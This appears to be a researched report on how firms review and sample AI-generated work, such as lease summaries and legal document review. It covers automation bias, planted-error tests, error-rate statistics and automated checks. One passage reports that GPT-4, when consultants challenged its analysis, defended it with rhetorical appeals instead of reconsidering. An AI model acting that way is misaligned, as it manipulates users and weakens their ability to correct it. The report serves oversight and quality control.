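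These surveys rely on self-reports from workers and executives in general, who may have no duty to review anything, so they are poor evidence of how often a surveyor or auditor skips a required review. They do show that a firm cannot assume staff will check AI work without being told to, or even when a policy requires it.

### How many errors reviewers find

The best-known experiment on professionals who use AI dates from 2023, when Boston Consulting Group (BCG) tested 758 of its own consultants with the help of academics (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI*). Some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and brief training in writing prompts. *Harnessing Abundance* (2026) reports that on 18 tasks that suited the model, such as market segmentation and writing, consultants with AI worked 25.1% faster and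 produced work of over 40% higher quality.

The researchers also set a task that looked ordinary but that they knew GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants had to solve a business case by combining interviews with a spreadsheet. *AI and jobs* (2025) reports that those with AI were 18% to 30% faster but 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer, although the quality of their recommendations improved. The training seems to have reduced accuracy further. *Harnessing Abundance* puts the drop in correct answers at 24% for consultants who had the training and 13% for those who had only the model.

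The experiment does not give a detection rate, because the consultants worked with GPT-4, now an old model, instead of reviewing a finished draft. To measure a detection rate, researchers have to give reviewers work with known errors in it. The clearest results from such tests come from other occupations.

*EduPanel* (2026) tested whether education experts could detect errors that researchers had planted in some AI ratings of teaching videos. The experts detected 29% of the errors when the rating was off by two points, 41% when it was off by three and 55% when it was off by four, the largest error planted.

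*Augmentation or erosion?* reports an older experiment in which wrong suggestions misled even experienced radiologists. Each of the 27 participants read 50 mammograms alongside a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The radiologists were choosing a category from an image, and the researchers made up the suggestions, so the figures do not transfer to a surveyor reviewing a lease. But experience reduced the effect without removing it, so a firm should not expect seniority alone to protect it from wrong suggestions.

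Review can also work well. *For the record*, a survey of research on medical note-taking software, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In a simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note. In the hospital study of discharge notes, the one fabricated passage described a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed it, and the one who missed it was the least experienced.

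Of the surveying firm's 160 faulty drafts each month, 114 would go out if reviewers caught 29% of them, and about 20 if they caught 88%. The published catch rates vary too much, and come from work too unlike lease summaries, for the firm to borrow one of them. Its assumed 75% lies within the published range, but it has to measure the rate on its own drafts.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two errors that result. People follow wrong advice, or they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. A surveyor using an AI summary could accept the wrong notice deadline, or fail to look for a restriction on alterations because the summary does not mention one.

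*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which teachers reviewed identical student work with a deliberately wrong score. The score was labelled as coming from either a person or an AI system. More than 1,300 teachers took part, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. When the score was too harsh, the teachers' corrected marks were 22% further from the right mark if the score was labelled as AI-generated. When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The teachers' belief that the AI was capable and responsible explained more than half of the effect.

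Some professionals are instead biased against AI outputs. The Illinois CPA Society (2026) describes experienced auditors who discount advice supported by AI, partly because it seems to threaten the value of their expertise. Making reviewers more suspicious of everything would therefore not be enough. A surveyor who rejects correct dates, for example, wastes time and may replace them with wrong ones.

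Polished writing makes AI errors harder to notice. When a junior surveyor doesn't understand a clause, they often write about it vaguely or clumsily, and senior surveyors learn to check those passages first. A language model writes equally well whether it is right or wrong. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* argues that lawyers' proofreading skills are badly suited to these errors, and that carelessness is not the main reason so many lawyers have missed them. The BCG result fits this account, since the consultants' recommendations got better while their answers got worse. However, *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent language increases automation bias, but found no studies that tested this directly.

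Asking a language model how it reached a doubtful conclusion, as a partner might ask a junior, can backfire. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports on a study of 244 BCG consultants. When they challenged an AI analysis, the model tended to produce more arguments for it, with appeals to credibility, logic and emotion, instead of reconsidering. MIT Sloan identifies the model as GPT-4, and later models may respond differently. Even so, a model's defence of its answer also needs checking, so a surveyor who doubts its reading of a lease would do better to go back to the lease.

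Time pressure has a more predictable effect. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an American public defender predicted that colleagues short of time would be tempted to take AI output at face value. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a way to estimate the cost by treating review as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is:

**detection rate = 1 − e^(−V/κ)**

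Here κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error when there is one. If κ is 10 minutes for a lease summary, a surveyor needs about 14 minutes to reach a detection rate of 75% and 21 minutes to reach 87.5%. Each additional seven minutes halves the number of undetected errors. Across 4,000 summaries a month, an extra seven minutes each adds about 460 hours of work. If a backlog cuts the average review from 14 minutes to seven, detection falls to 50% and the firm releases 80 faulty summaries instead of 40.

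Lijo's model also explains why reviewers check less when errors are rare. If a worker wants to minimise total time, including the time someone later spends on errors that got through, checking is worthwhile only when the share of faulty drafts is above κ/(c − R). Here κ is the time needed to check a draft, c is the time lost to a released error, and R is the time needed to repair an error before release. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, c is 600 and R is 10, so the threshold is about 0.85%.

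Above the threshold, a worker who knows the true error rate spends less time checking as the tool improves, so the work gets faster, but the released error rate stays at 0.85%.

The person who decides how long to check may also not bear the cost of a mistake. A missed deadline could cost the retailer £900,000, but a surveyor with a backlog sees only the minutes saved by checking less. Reviewers seldom know the true error rate. Lijo tested what happens when they underestimate it, using an AI reviewer to check business briefs against company filings. When told that the drafts had a tenth of their real error rate, the AI checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the real rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. Lijo notes that this is not direct evidence about people.

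Lawyers have particular difficulty deciding when they may check less. An American Bar Association opinion allows a lawyer to verify less if earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the tool. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that most of the evidence needed to establish that basis is missing. For example, a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents still has little evidence of how well it drafts arguments from long ones.

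People are also less likely to act on warning signs in work they inherit. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* describes an experiment in which a data analysis contained a warning sign of fraud. Among auditors who had developed the analysis themselves, 54% said more work was needed and raised it with their boss or the company's management, compared with 26% of those who had inherited it from a colleague. The analysis did not use generative AI, but a surveyor who receives an AI summary that a colleague has marked as checked is in much the same position as the auditors who inherited the analysis.

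### Independent views, linked sources and planted errors

Making reviewers form their own view first is meant to counter automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which people over-relied on AI less often when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. In *EduPanel*, experts seldom changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, revising 21% of them where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. Rating first may have protected them from the AI's mistakes, but they also made little use of its correct answers.

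Forming an independent view of a whole lease would mean writing the summary twice. The surveying firm could instead ask for one on just the terms most likely to cause a major error. The surveyor would enter the break date, notice period and conditions from the lease before the system displayed the draft, and software would show any differences between the two. The surveyor would have to settle each difference before the summary could go out.

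Linked sources help reviewers by making an output quicker to check. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* finds a similar pattern in medicine, where people defer to AI more when its answer is harder to verify. A link to the break clause is therefore likely to help more than the model's explanation of how it interpreted the clause.

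In Lijo's model, links lower κ, the average time to find an error. If they cut it from 10 minutes to 5, the same 14-minute review would catch 94% of errors instead of 75%, but it would not catch more omissions. Auditors who like such a tool also don't necessarily detect more errors with it. University of Hamburg's *AI in auditing* describes a tool that links passages in a company's management report to the legal disclosure requirements, but the study surveyed experienced auditors about it and did not test how many errors they found.

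Reviewers may gain more when they can question the record of how an AI system did its work. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built a research system that saves each step, and separate audit agents that can trace a claim or rerun an analysis. They planted errors in the system's work and asked people to find them. The share of reported findings that matched a planted error was nine times as high among people with an audit agent as among people who had only the paper and code. This ratio does not show how many errors either group missed, but it suggests that better checking tools can matter a great deal. An audit agent that reruns an analysis also gives the reviewer new evidence, unlike a model that only defends its answer.

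A firm can regularly test its reviewers by planting errors in drafts. A colleague takes a correct draft, changes a notice deadline or deletes a condition on a break right, and puts the draft in the review queue. The colleague keeps a list of the altered drafts and removes them all before release so that no planted error reaches a client. If reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 75%, although with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be from 60% to 86%.

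The estimate is useful only if the planted errors resemble real ones. The *EduPanel* results show how much easier large errors are to find, so a firm that planted only glaring mistakes would overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch. It should plant copies of errors the tool has made, including omissions.

Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert. Forty altered drafts a month would raise the share of faulty ones from 4% to about 5%, which few people would notice. If a much better tool got only 0.5% of drafts wrong, the same forty would triple the number of faulty drafts reviewers encountered, from 20 to 60. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), an Indian survey of 380 law students, offers some indirect evidence that encountering errors makes people more alert. Students who had come across fabricated citations said they checked AI output more often. But they were reporting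 their own habits, and people who check more are also more likely to discover fabrications. Planting errors is therefore better supported as a way to measure detection than as a way to improve it.

### A second reviewer

How much a second review helps depends partly on whether the two reviewers' misses are independent, meaning that an error the first reviewer missed is no harder than average for the second to find. If their misses are independent and each reviewer catches 75% of errors, the two together miss 25% of 25%, or 6.25%. The surveying firm would then release ten faulty summaries a month instead of forty.

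Some errors are harder for every reviewer to catch. The table shows what happens to the 160 faulty drafts in three cases where each reviewer, working alone, would still catch 75% of them.

| Review | Faulty drafts missed | Released error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40 | 1% |
| Two reviewers, with independent misses | 10 | 0.25% |
| Two reviewers. Both always catch half of the errors, and each has a 50% chance of catching any of the others. | 20 | 0.5% |
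| Two reviewers. Both always catch three-quarters of the errors and never catch the rest. | 40 | 1% |

The last row could describe two surveyors who both read the summary carefully without opening the lease. Both would catch every contradiction and miss every omission, so the second would find nothing the first had missed. More generally, if two equally good reviewers work separately, the share of errors that both miss is 0.25² plus the variance, across errors, in the chance that a reviewer catches each one. That variance is 0.0625 in the third row and 0.1875 in the fourth.

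*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) shows the benefit and the limit of combining reviewers, although its reviewers were AI systems. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93 because they missed different errors. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. *For the record* notes that omissions may be especially hard for people to find too.

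Two reviewers can also make each other less careful. If each surveyor relies a little on the other and catches only 60% of errors, the pair misses 16% even if their misses are independent, and 26 faulty summaries go out. If the first surveyor relaxes to 60% and the second approves everything without looking, 64 go out, more than would get past a single reviewer who believes that nobody else will check.

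The two surveyors are less likely to miss the same errors if the firm gives them different work. One could check the summary's statements against the lease while the other looks in the lease for terms the summary omits, and neither would see the other's notes until both had finished. The second reviewer should also have no stake in the first answer. Wenzel Reyes of the software company MindBridge told Accounting Today that a person who had issued a report would naturally say they were comfortable with it. For higher-risk audits, Forvis Mazars uses a partner or managing director from outside the team as a reviewer.

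A second review of all 4,000 summaries would double the cost, so the firm might reserve it for leases with a break right or another term that could cause a large loss. The firm could use software for the second review of the rest. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, AI models found inconsistencies in published medical guidelines that human reviewers had missed, but only when explicitly instructed to look for errors.

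## Estimating the error rate from a sample

The surveying firm has so far assumed that 1% of its released summaries contain a major error. It could measure the actual rate by rechecking all 4,000 summaries from a month, but checking a random sample takes far less work. For high-volume work, the RICS standard by Pullinger and Rowlands requires random dip samples at regular intervals anyway. In a dip sample, somebody checks a random selection of outputs in full to judge the quality of the rest.

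The standard gives no sample size and does not define a regular interval. It requires the firm's AI policy to explain how people will oversee the tool, and gives dip samples as one example. The firm must also keep a risk register that records how likely the tool is to produce errors, and update it at least once a quarter. A large enough monthly sample could supply the evidence for that entry.

### How many summaries to check

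Suppose a share p of released summaries contains a major error. One summary chosen at random is sound with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If that probability is 5% or less, a process with an error rate of p would seldom produce a sample with no errors in it. A firm that finds no errors can then conclude with 95% confidence that its true rate is below p. Solving for n gives:

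**n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)**

| Error rate to rule out | Summaries to check, with no major error found |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

Dividing 3 by the error rate gives almost the same numbers. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, recommend this "rule of three" to lawyers checking what their software has discarded. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells such software, but the rule is standard statistics.

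The number of summaries a firm needs to check hardly depends on the total. If exactly 40 of the firm's 4,000 summaries are faulty, it needs to check 288, and a firm with a hundred times as many summaries and the same error rate would need to check only about ten more. Checking a fixed percentage therefore works badly. Ahmadia and colleagues report that lawyers who supervise manual document review commonly recheck 5% to 15% of the documents. At the surveying firm, 5% is 200 summaries, and if all 200 were sound, the firm could rule out an error rate above 1.5%. A smaller firm with 400 summaries a month would check 20, and if all 20 were sound, it could rule out only rates above about 14%. It could combine several months' samples, but the result would be an average over a period in which the tool might have changed.

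### Two errors in 300

Suppose the surveying firm checks 300 summaries and finds major errors in two. The observed rate is 0.67%, which is below the 1% tolerance, but this isn't enough for the head of the lease team to report that the firm has met it. With so few errors, another random sample from the same month could easily have contained none or five.

The usual way to allow for this is to calculate an upper limit, the true error rate at which only one sample in twenty would contain two errors or fewer. For two errors in 300, the limit is about 2.1%. The same calculation in the other direction gives a lower limit of about 0.12%. The firm could be releasing anywhere from five to 84 faulty summaries a month, so it has not shown that it meets its tolerance.

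More checking narrows the range slowly. Ahmadia and colleagues give an example with 10 errors in a sample of 1,500, also a rate of 0.67%. Their 95% interval runs from about 0.35% to 1.2%, so even with five times as much checking, the firm would not have shown that its error rate was below 1%.

### Good processes that fail the test

Requiring 299 summaries without an error protects clients, but it also fails processes well within the tolerance. If the true error rate is 0.5%, the chance that 299 randomly chosen summaries are all free of errors is 0.995²⁹⁹, or about 22%. The firm would fail its own test in most months even though it releases half as many errors as it allows.

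With a larger sample, reviewers can allow a few errors without making a bad process more likely to pass. In every row of this table, a process with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing.

| Summaries checked | Most major errors allowed | Chance that a process with a 0.5% rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% |
| 473 | 1 | 32% |
| 628 | 2 | 39% |
| 773 | 3 | 46% |
| 1,049 | 5 | 57% |

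The firm would have to check about 1,940 summaries, or about 320 a month for six months, to give the better process an 80% chance of passing. A process that barely meets its tolerance will almost never pass, however many summaries the firm checks. A firm that wants to show that its error rate is below 1% therefore needs an actual rate well below 1%.

An error in the sample does not show that the process is bad. If the firm checks 300 summaries, finding no errors is good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, and finding seven or more is good evidence that it is above 1%. One to six errors is not good evidence either way, so it makes sense to check more summaries. The firm should write down in advance how far it will extend the sample and how many errors it will then allow. If it keeps checking until the figures look good enough, a bad process has a much higher than 5% chance of passing.

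The firm can also estimate the released error rate by multiplying the error rate in drafts by the share of errors that reviewers miss. Errors are more common in drafts than in released work, so a sample of the same size measures their rate with less relative uncertainty. If 12 of 300 drafts contain a major error, the draft error rate is 4%. If reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted errors, they miss 25%, so the released rate should be about 1%. But the true detection rate could be anywhere from 60% to 86%, and that uncertainty alone puts the released rate between 0.56% and 1.6%.

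### The tolerable rate in auditing

Auditors have long had to draw conclusions from small samples. *AS 2315* is the audit sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the US. Auditors use it, among other things, to test controls, such as a company's rule that a manager must approve every payment. The auditor checks a sample of payments and counts the deviations, meaning payments without evidence of approval.

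Before choosing the sample, the auditor sets a tolerable rate, the highest deviation rate at which they could still rely on the control as planned. A rate of 5% or less might be reasonable if they intend to rely on the control heavily and will do no other tests of it, and 10% or more if they will also interview staff or watch them apply it. The sample size depends on the tolerable rate, the rate the auditor expects to find, and the risk they will accept of trusting a control that works less well than the sample suggests. Auditors who put a number on that risk might choose 5% to 10%.

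In the standard's example, the tolerable rate is 5% and the auditor examines 60 items. If the auditor finds no deviations, they may conclude that the risk that the true rate exceeds 5% is acceptably low. If they find two or more, the risk may be too high. These conclusions agree with the formula, which requires 59 items without deviations for a tolerable rate of 5%. The example does not cover exactly one deviation, but the upper limit would then be about 7.7%, so a strict auditor would not accept that result either.

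A surveying firm should not adopt 5% as its tolerance for wrong summaries just because auditors use it for deviations, which are failures to follow a procedure. The PCAOB expects misstatements to be rarer than deviations, because a payment that nobody approved may still be correct. At the surveying firm, a deviation would be a summary that went out without a completed review record. The firm could use the same sample to count missing records and major errors, but it would need a separate tolerance for each.

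The auditing standard also distinguishes two wrong conclusions an auditor can draw from a sample. An auditor who trusts a weak control may miss a misstatement. Rejecting a sound control creates extra work, but that work would ordinarily lead the auditor to the right conclusion. The surveying firm faces a similar imbalance. When a good process fails the test, surveyors spend time on more checks, but when a bad one passes, clients go on receiving wrong break dates. This is a reason to prefer a strict test, although staff may stop taking the test seriously if it fails a good process in almost four months out of five.

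### Random, stratified and targeted samples

All these calculations assume that every released summary had the same chance of selection. A manager who picks out a few typical files does not give every summary an equal chance, even without meaning to flatter the results. The firm should number all of the month's summaries and have software choose at random, or take every thirteenth from a random starting point, which gives a sample of about 308. The PCAOB accepts both methods and prefers auditors to select from the entire period they are testing. If the surveying firm sampled only on the last Friday of each month, it would measure the quality of work on those days alone, and staff would soon know which day mattered.

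The firm should also draw its sample from the list of uploaded leases, because a sample of released summaries will never include a lease that the software skipped. Similarly, an auditor cannot find a company's unrecorded debts by sampling its recorded ones. If nobody can find the lease for a chosen summary, the checker should not substitute an easier file. Auditors testing a control ordinarily count an item they cannot examine as a deviation.

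In a stratified sample, the firm divides the summaries into groups and samples each group separately. Suppose 3,600 of the 4,000 leases follow a standard form, and the other 400 are unusual or badly scanned. A simple random sample of 300 would include only about 30 of the difficult leases, too few to say much about them. The firm instead checks 150 from each group:

| Group | Leases | Checked | Major errors found | Observed rate | Estimated faulty summaries |
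|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,600 | 150 | 1 | 0.67% | 24 |
| Difficult | 400 | 150 | 8 | 5.3% | 21 |
| All | 4,000 | 300 | 9 | 1.1% (weighted) | 45 |

Because half of the 300 checks went to a tenth of the leases, the nine errors found do not imply an overall error rate of 3%. The firm has to estimate the number of faulty summaries in each group and add them up, which gives about 45, or 1.1%. This estimate is hardly more precise than one from a simple random sample of 300, but stratifying gave the firm strong evidence of a problem with difficult leases, so it can spend its money on a second review of those. Ahmadia and colleagues consider a simple random sample sufficient for most document reviews, and would stratify only with a specific reason to expect groups to differ.

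A targeted sample consists of the files that somebody expects to be wrong or that would do the most damage if they were. It is an efficient way to find errors: at the rates in the table, 100 checks of difficult leases would find about five, compared with one from 100 checks across all leases. But the error rate in a targeted sample is not an estimate of the rate across all files. If surveyors pick 50 summaries that worry them and find six errors, the 12% rate describes only those 50 and depends on how well the surveyors judge which summaries are likely to be wrong. Errors that clients report have the same limitation, because clients notice some kinds of error far more than others.

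Firms can use both kinds of sample if they keep the results separate. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors examine every item for which they cannot accept any sampling risk, and those items are not part of the sample. The surveying firm might check all 100 summaries where a mistake could cost the client more than £1 million, and find two with major errors. If it then checks a random sample of 300 from the other 3,900 and finds two more, that suggests 26 in the 3,900. The estimated total is 28 of the 4,000 summaries, or 0.7%.

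### When the checkers miss errors

People who check a sample miss errors for the same reasons as other reviewers, and a larger sample does not fix this. The PCAOB observes that an auditor who does not recognise a misstatement in a document would miss it even after examining every item.

If the firm knows how often its checkers miss errors, it can correct the estimate. Suppose they detect 80% of major errors and never report a false one. The observed rate is then 80% of the true rate, so the firm divides by 0.8. Two errors found in 300 summaries then give an estimate of 0.83% instead of 0.67%, and the upper limit rises from 2.1% to 2.6%. To rule out a 1% rate, the checkers must find no major errors in 373 summaries instead of 299.

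The 80% detection rate is itself an estimate. If it comes from checkers finding 32 of 40 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 90%, which would put the corrected error rate between 0.74% and 1.03%.

The correction can also be too small, because the errors left in released summaries are ones that a reviewer has already missed. In the earlier case, surveyors catch 75% of errors in drafts because they always catch half of them and have a 50% chance of catching each of the others. The released summaries contain only the harder errors, and the person checking the dip sample finds half of those. If the true released rate is 1%, the checker will find a rate of about 0.5%. Dividing by 0.75 gives 0.67%, so the firm will think it is comfortably within its tolerance. To measure how well people check a dip sample, the firm should therefore plant errors like those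 that earlier reviewers missed.

Checkers can also report errors that are not there. If d is the detection rate and f is the share of sound summaries that they wrongly mark as faulty, then:

**true rate = (observed rate − f) / (d − f)**

When errors are rare, even a few false alarms greatly inflate the observed error rate. If f is 0.5% and d is 80%, an observed rate of 0.67% means a true rate of 0.21%. The simplest protection is to check every discrepancy against the lease before counting it as an error, which brings f close to zero.

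Ahmadia and colleagues recommend two passes for this kind of check. In the first, the checkers decide each case without knowing the original decision, so that it cannot influence theirs. In the second, they review each case where they disagreed with the original, change their own decision if they were wrong, and log the changes.

### Recall and the elusion test

Lawyers use similar methods to find out what their software has missed. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search through hundreds of thousands of documents and hand over the relevant ones, which American lawyers call responsive. A search's recall is the share of all relevant documents that it finds. This is equivalent to a detection rate, with relevant documents in place of errors. Its precision is the share of the documents it selects that are relevant.

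Suppose software sorts 100,000 documents, marks 20,000 as relevant and discards 80,000. Lawyers check the selected documents and find that 16,000 are relevant, so precision is 80%. To calculate recall, they also need to know how many relevant documents are among the 80,000 that nobody has read. In an elusion test, they read a random sample of the discarded documents and count the relevant ones. If the rate, known as elusion, is 1%, about 800 relevant documents remain in the discarded set:

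**recall = relevant documents found / (relevant documents found + elusion × documents discarded)**

Here recall is 16,000 / 16,800, or 95.2%. If the 1% estimate came from 15 relevant documents in a sample of 1,500, true recall could be anywhere from about 92% to 97%.

Recall can be low even when elusion is low. If the software had found only 800 relevant documents, the same 1% elusion would mean that it had missed half of the relevant documents. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, a search of a million documents finds 55,000 relevant ones and leaves 45,000 among the 900,000 it discards, so elusion is 5% but recall is only 55%. A lawyer who subtracts 5% from 100% and reports recall of 95% has made a serious mistake.

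When relevant documents are rare, recall is also hard to measure precisely. In another example from Ahmadia and colleagues, about 2% of 500,000 documents are relevant, and lawyers find ten relevant ones in a sample of 1,500 discarded documents. The estimated recall is 67%, but the 95% interval runs from 41% to 83%. Lawyers often quote 385 as the sample size needed to estimate recall to within five percentage points, but Ahmadia and colleagues point out that the sample needs 385 relevant documents. If 2% of documents are relevant, a random sample would need more than 19,000 documents to include that many.

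An elusion test would also work for the FRC's hypothetical contract tool. An auditor could sample the contracts that scored below the threshold to estimate how many risky ones the tool missed.

### Generative AI in document review

The law firm Redgrave published the most closely examined recent test in June 2026. It used 45,004 public documents from litigation about opioid painkillers. A document was relevant only if it showed compliance with, violation of, or reckless disregard for certain federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. In one review, a lawyer wrote instructions for aiR, Relativity's generative AI tool, which then classified every document. In the other, 24 people reviewed documents using older machine-learning software, which learns from reviewers' decisions and chooses what they read next. An expert who had not seen either set of results then read a random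 sample of 1,000 documents and judged 73 relevant.

Keeling reports the findings of his firm's study in *Results Are In*, on Relativity's website. Cormack and Grossman (2026) independently reanalysed the data and give the 95% intervals in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*.

| | Generative AI | People with machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 87.7% (77.9% to 94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3% to 75.3%) |
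| Precision | 28.6% (22.8% to 35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4% to 48.4%) |
| Elusion | 1% | 3% |
| Human time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

The percentages imply that the AI found 64 of the 73 relevant documents and the human team found 47. The intervals are wide because each recall figure depends on only 73 of the 1,000 sampled documents.

The human team also ran its own standard check on the documents it had set aside. Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR* that this check put the team's recall at 100%, while a random sample of the whole collection put it at 64%. When a reviewer wrongly rejected a relevant document, the software learned from the mistake as if it were a correct example, and the check could not detect this. A firm should therefore sample everything that went through the process, including outputs that a person has already approved or rejected. Ahmadia and colleagues likewise recommend a single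 random sample across the whole collection when a firm has combined several review methods.

The expert later re-examined 151 documents that he had judged irrelevant and the AI had judged relevant, this time with the AI's reasons in front of him, and changed his mind about ten. Cameron calculates that the expert had originally missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%. But he did not re-examine the documents he had judged relevant, and nobody independent decided whether the AI's reasons were right or merely persuasive. A firm that lets its checkers reconsider their decisions should include disagreements in both directions and send the difficult ones to somebody else.

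Cormack and Grossman argue that the comparison was unfair because the human review counted a document as selected only if the older software found it and a contract lawyer then agreed that it was relevant. Nobody filtered the AI's selections in this way. When contract lawyers had the final say in both reviews, recall was 64% for the older software and 59.5% for the AI. Without human review, recall was 97.2% for the older software and 88% for the AI, although using the older software that way would probably cost too much. A third method, which learned from 2,000 of the contract lawyers' decisions, performed about as well as the AI. Cormack and Grossman developed that method, so they also have an interest in the result, but their objection doesn't depend on it.

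Much of the difference came from disagreement about what was relevant. The contract lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert accepted, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the lawyers accepted. Cormack and Grossman measure agreement by dividing the number of documents both reviewers accept by the number that at least one accepts. By this measure, the expert and the contract lawyers scored 32%. In earlier studies, pairs of professional reviewers scored between 16% and 35%, and one archivist who judged the same documents at different times scored between 60% and 81%. A measured recall of 88% therefore means that the review found 88% of the documents one particular person would have accepted.

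Other published figures are higher, but the evidence behind them is harder to assess. Syllo, which sells an AI review system, claimed in a March 2025 press release that its last ten completed reviews had average recall of 97.8% and precision of 79.7%. Lawyers from seven firms contributed to the white paper behind the claim, but the figures are Syllo's own estimates. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a study by Omrani and colleagues in which a generative AI system had recall of 96%, compared with about 55% for human reviewers.

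*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, gives an example of how to check a recent model. Claude Opus 5.5 screened the titles and abstracts of research papers. An engineer who did not know its decisions then judged a random sample of 322 papers and agreed with the model on 91.4%. The model had excluded two of the 53 papers the engineer would have kept, or 3.8%. Because that figure is based on only 53 papers, the true rate of wrongful exclusion could be as high as 13%.

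*LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), which covers this kind of screening, recommends that researchers report how many items the model correctly and incorrectly included and excluded, along with any invalid responses. Anyone deploying a model should also decide beforehand what share of relevant items it may miss, and justify that figure with the people affected. Law firms have little other guidance. Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails before greenlights* (2026) reports that, as of January 2026, no US authority had declared it reasonable to use generative AI to decide which documents are relevant.

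All of these figures measure yes-or-no decisions. Cameron stresses that the Redgrave study tested no summaries or chronologies, and that nobody has an answer key for such work. A written performance criterion partly solves this problem for the surveying firm, because reviewers can then decide, yes or no, whether each lease summary contains a major error. Two surveyors should nearly always agree on whether a break date matches the lease, but they will agree less often on whether the description of a repairing duty is misleading. The firm should therefore have two people judge some of the sample separately and report how often they disagree.

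## Automated checks and changes over time

A dip sample of 300 leaves 3,700 of the month's lease summaries unchecked, but software can check all 4,000. Firms mainly use three kinds of automated check: fixed rules, test sets of documents with known answers, and model judges, which are language models that grade an AI system's outputs.

| Check | How it works | What it can catch in lease summaries | What it can miss |
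|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Code compares each draft with conditions that the firm wrote in advance | Two different rents in one summary | A break condition that the draft leaves out |
| Test set | The tool summarises leases for which surveyors have already written the right answers | A new version of the tool that drops break conditions | A mistake in a client's lease, or in a type of lease that the set lacks |
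| Model judge | A language model compares the draft with the lease or with a reference answer | A description of a clause that changes its meaning | A clause that the judge also misreads |

### Fixed rules and citations

The FRC gives examples of rules for outputs: a set format, figures within plausible ranges, a source for each statement, and numbers that agree with each other. The surveying firm could require every heading to have an entry, the rent to be the same throughout, and the last day for notice to equal the break date minus the notice period. These rules would catch the conflicting rents and the wrong deadline in the shop-lease example. They cost almost nothing to run and always give the same result for the same draft.

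A rule can still pass a wrong answer if the model extracted the wrong information. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a study of AI systems taking a Polish exam in public procurement law, describes a tool that checks whether a company appealed in time. A language model extracts the start date and length of the appeal period, and ordinary code calculates the deadline. The best model, GPT-4.1, extracted the right start date in 97% of 101 cases. In the other 3%, the code would calculate correctly from the wrong date. Similarly, if the lease tool misreads six months' notice as three, the deadline in its summary will match the misread notice period and pass the check.

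Rules are good at catching invented citations, because code can look up a case in a database or a clause number in the lease. But the cited case or clause can exist and still not support the claim. Suppose the summary says the tenant may leave early and cites clause 14.2. The summary passes because the lease has a clause 14.2, but that clause gives the landlord the right to end the lease.

In the Polish exam, three AI systems also had to write a judgment, and the jury gave all of them zero for their use of legal provisions. One system, Bielik, had cited real articles of the procurement law, but most were already in the exam question, and it cited another without any analysis. A check that the articles existed would not have caught these problems.

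The firm could also make the tool quote the clause, and have code confirm that the quoted words appear in the lease. This would stop invented quotations, but an accurate quotation can still leave out a condition that follows it, such as "provided that the tenant hands back the shop empty". Deciding whether a source supports a claim requires a person or a model judge to interpret both.

### Test sets and the Linklaters platform

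Linklaters described in July 2025 how it tests its own AI tools. Staff write reference answers to a set of legal tasks, and a platform compares each tool's outputs with them. It measures each output's length and its Levenshtein distance from the reference, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. A model then labels the pair "match" or "mismatch" based on whether the two texts mean the same thing.

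The judge is necessary because similarity in wording doesn't establish whether an answer is correct. If the reference deadline is "24 September 2027", the answer "24 December 2027" is only three character changes away but wrong, while "six months before 24 March 2028" is correct but worded very differently.

Data scientists at Linklaters must test any change to a tool against the reference answers before they add the code to the shared version of the software. The firm also uses the platform to compare new models with existing ones and to track performance over time. Its expert-marked benchmark of 50 legal questions is a slower cross-check. The article does not report how often the judge's verdicts agree with those of the firm's lawyers.

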